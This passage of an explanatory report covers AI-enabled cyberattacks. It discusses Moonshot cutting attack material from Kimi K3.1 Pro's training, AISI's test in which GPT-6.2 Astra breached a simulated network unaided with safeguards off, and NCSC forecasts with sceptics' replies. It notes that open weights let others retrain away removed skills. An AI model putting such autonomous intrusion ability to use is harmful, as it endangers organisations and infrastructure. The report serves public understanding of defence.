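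Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model failed about twice as often as a result, but an attacker who can try again may hardly notice the difference. It was also still much better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. The release in November allowed outsiders to test the reduced version, but not the one that scored 90.5%. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which might restore some of what Moonshot removed.

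Removing attack material from a model's training data probably does little to stop the model from helping attackers avoid mistakes. The errors that ruin ransomware are mostly ordinary programming errors, such as overwriting a value that the program needs later, and every customer wants a model with the skills to prevent them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A developer can't remove a model's ability to store an encryption key correctly without making the model worse for banks and hospitals.

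Refusals and bans may do more to preserve attackers' mistakes, because they push criminals towards weaker models. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 misused cryptography far more often than GPT-5.5. But defenders' advantage is temporary, because open models are about four to six months behind the best closed ones, according to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

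### Official forecasts and the sceptics' reply

In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC said it was highly likely (roughly 80 to 90% in British intelligence assessments) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

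AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described the institute's hardest test to date. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of $168, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such use. The NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

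At $168 an attempt, many mistakes would matter less to the attacker. A person who spends weeks on an intrusion can lose all that work to one error, but someone running hundreds of cheap attempts can accept the failures.

Sceptics have several good replies. Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the test does not show whether a security team would have caught the models. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC itself cautions against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It found that the recent AI-assisted attacks used no new weaknesses and that good standard practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Officials acknowledged in early November that the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities had not yet led to a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally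 significant in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, although a change in how it classifies incidents could explain some of the fall.

The later report of a marked rise isn't conclusive, because attackers who would have struck anyway may just have changed tools. But most of the sceptics' best evidence predates the models that solved Zero Energy. Their point about standard practice is also less reassuring than it seems, since many organisations do not follow it. Horne said that Britain had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap".

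Officials also differ over which side AI will help more. The annual review predicts that defenders will keep a structural advantage if they invest, because they control their own networks and can change them. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding vulnerabilities, the advantage will come from work where people can still add something, such as recruiting insiders.
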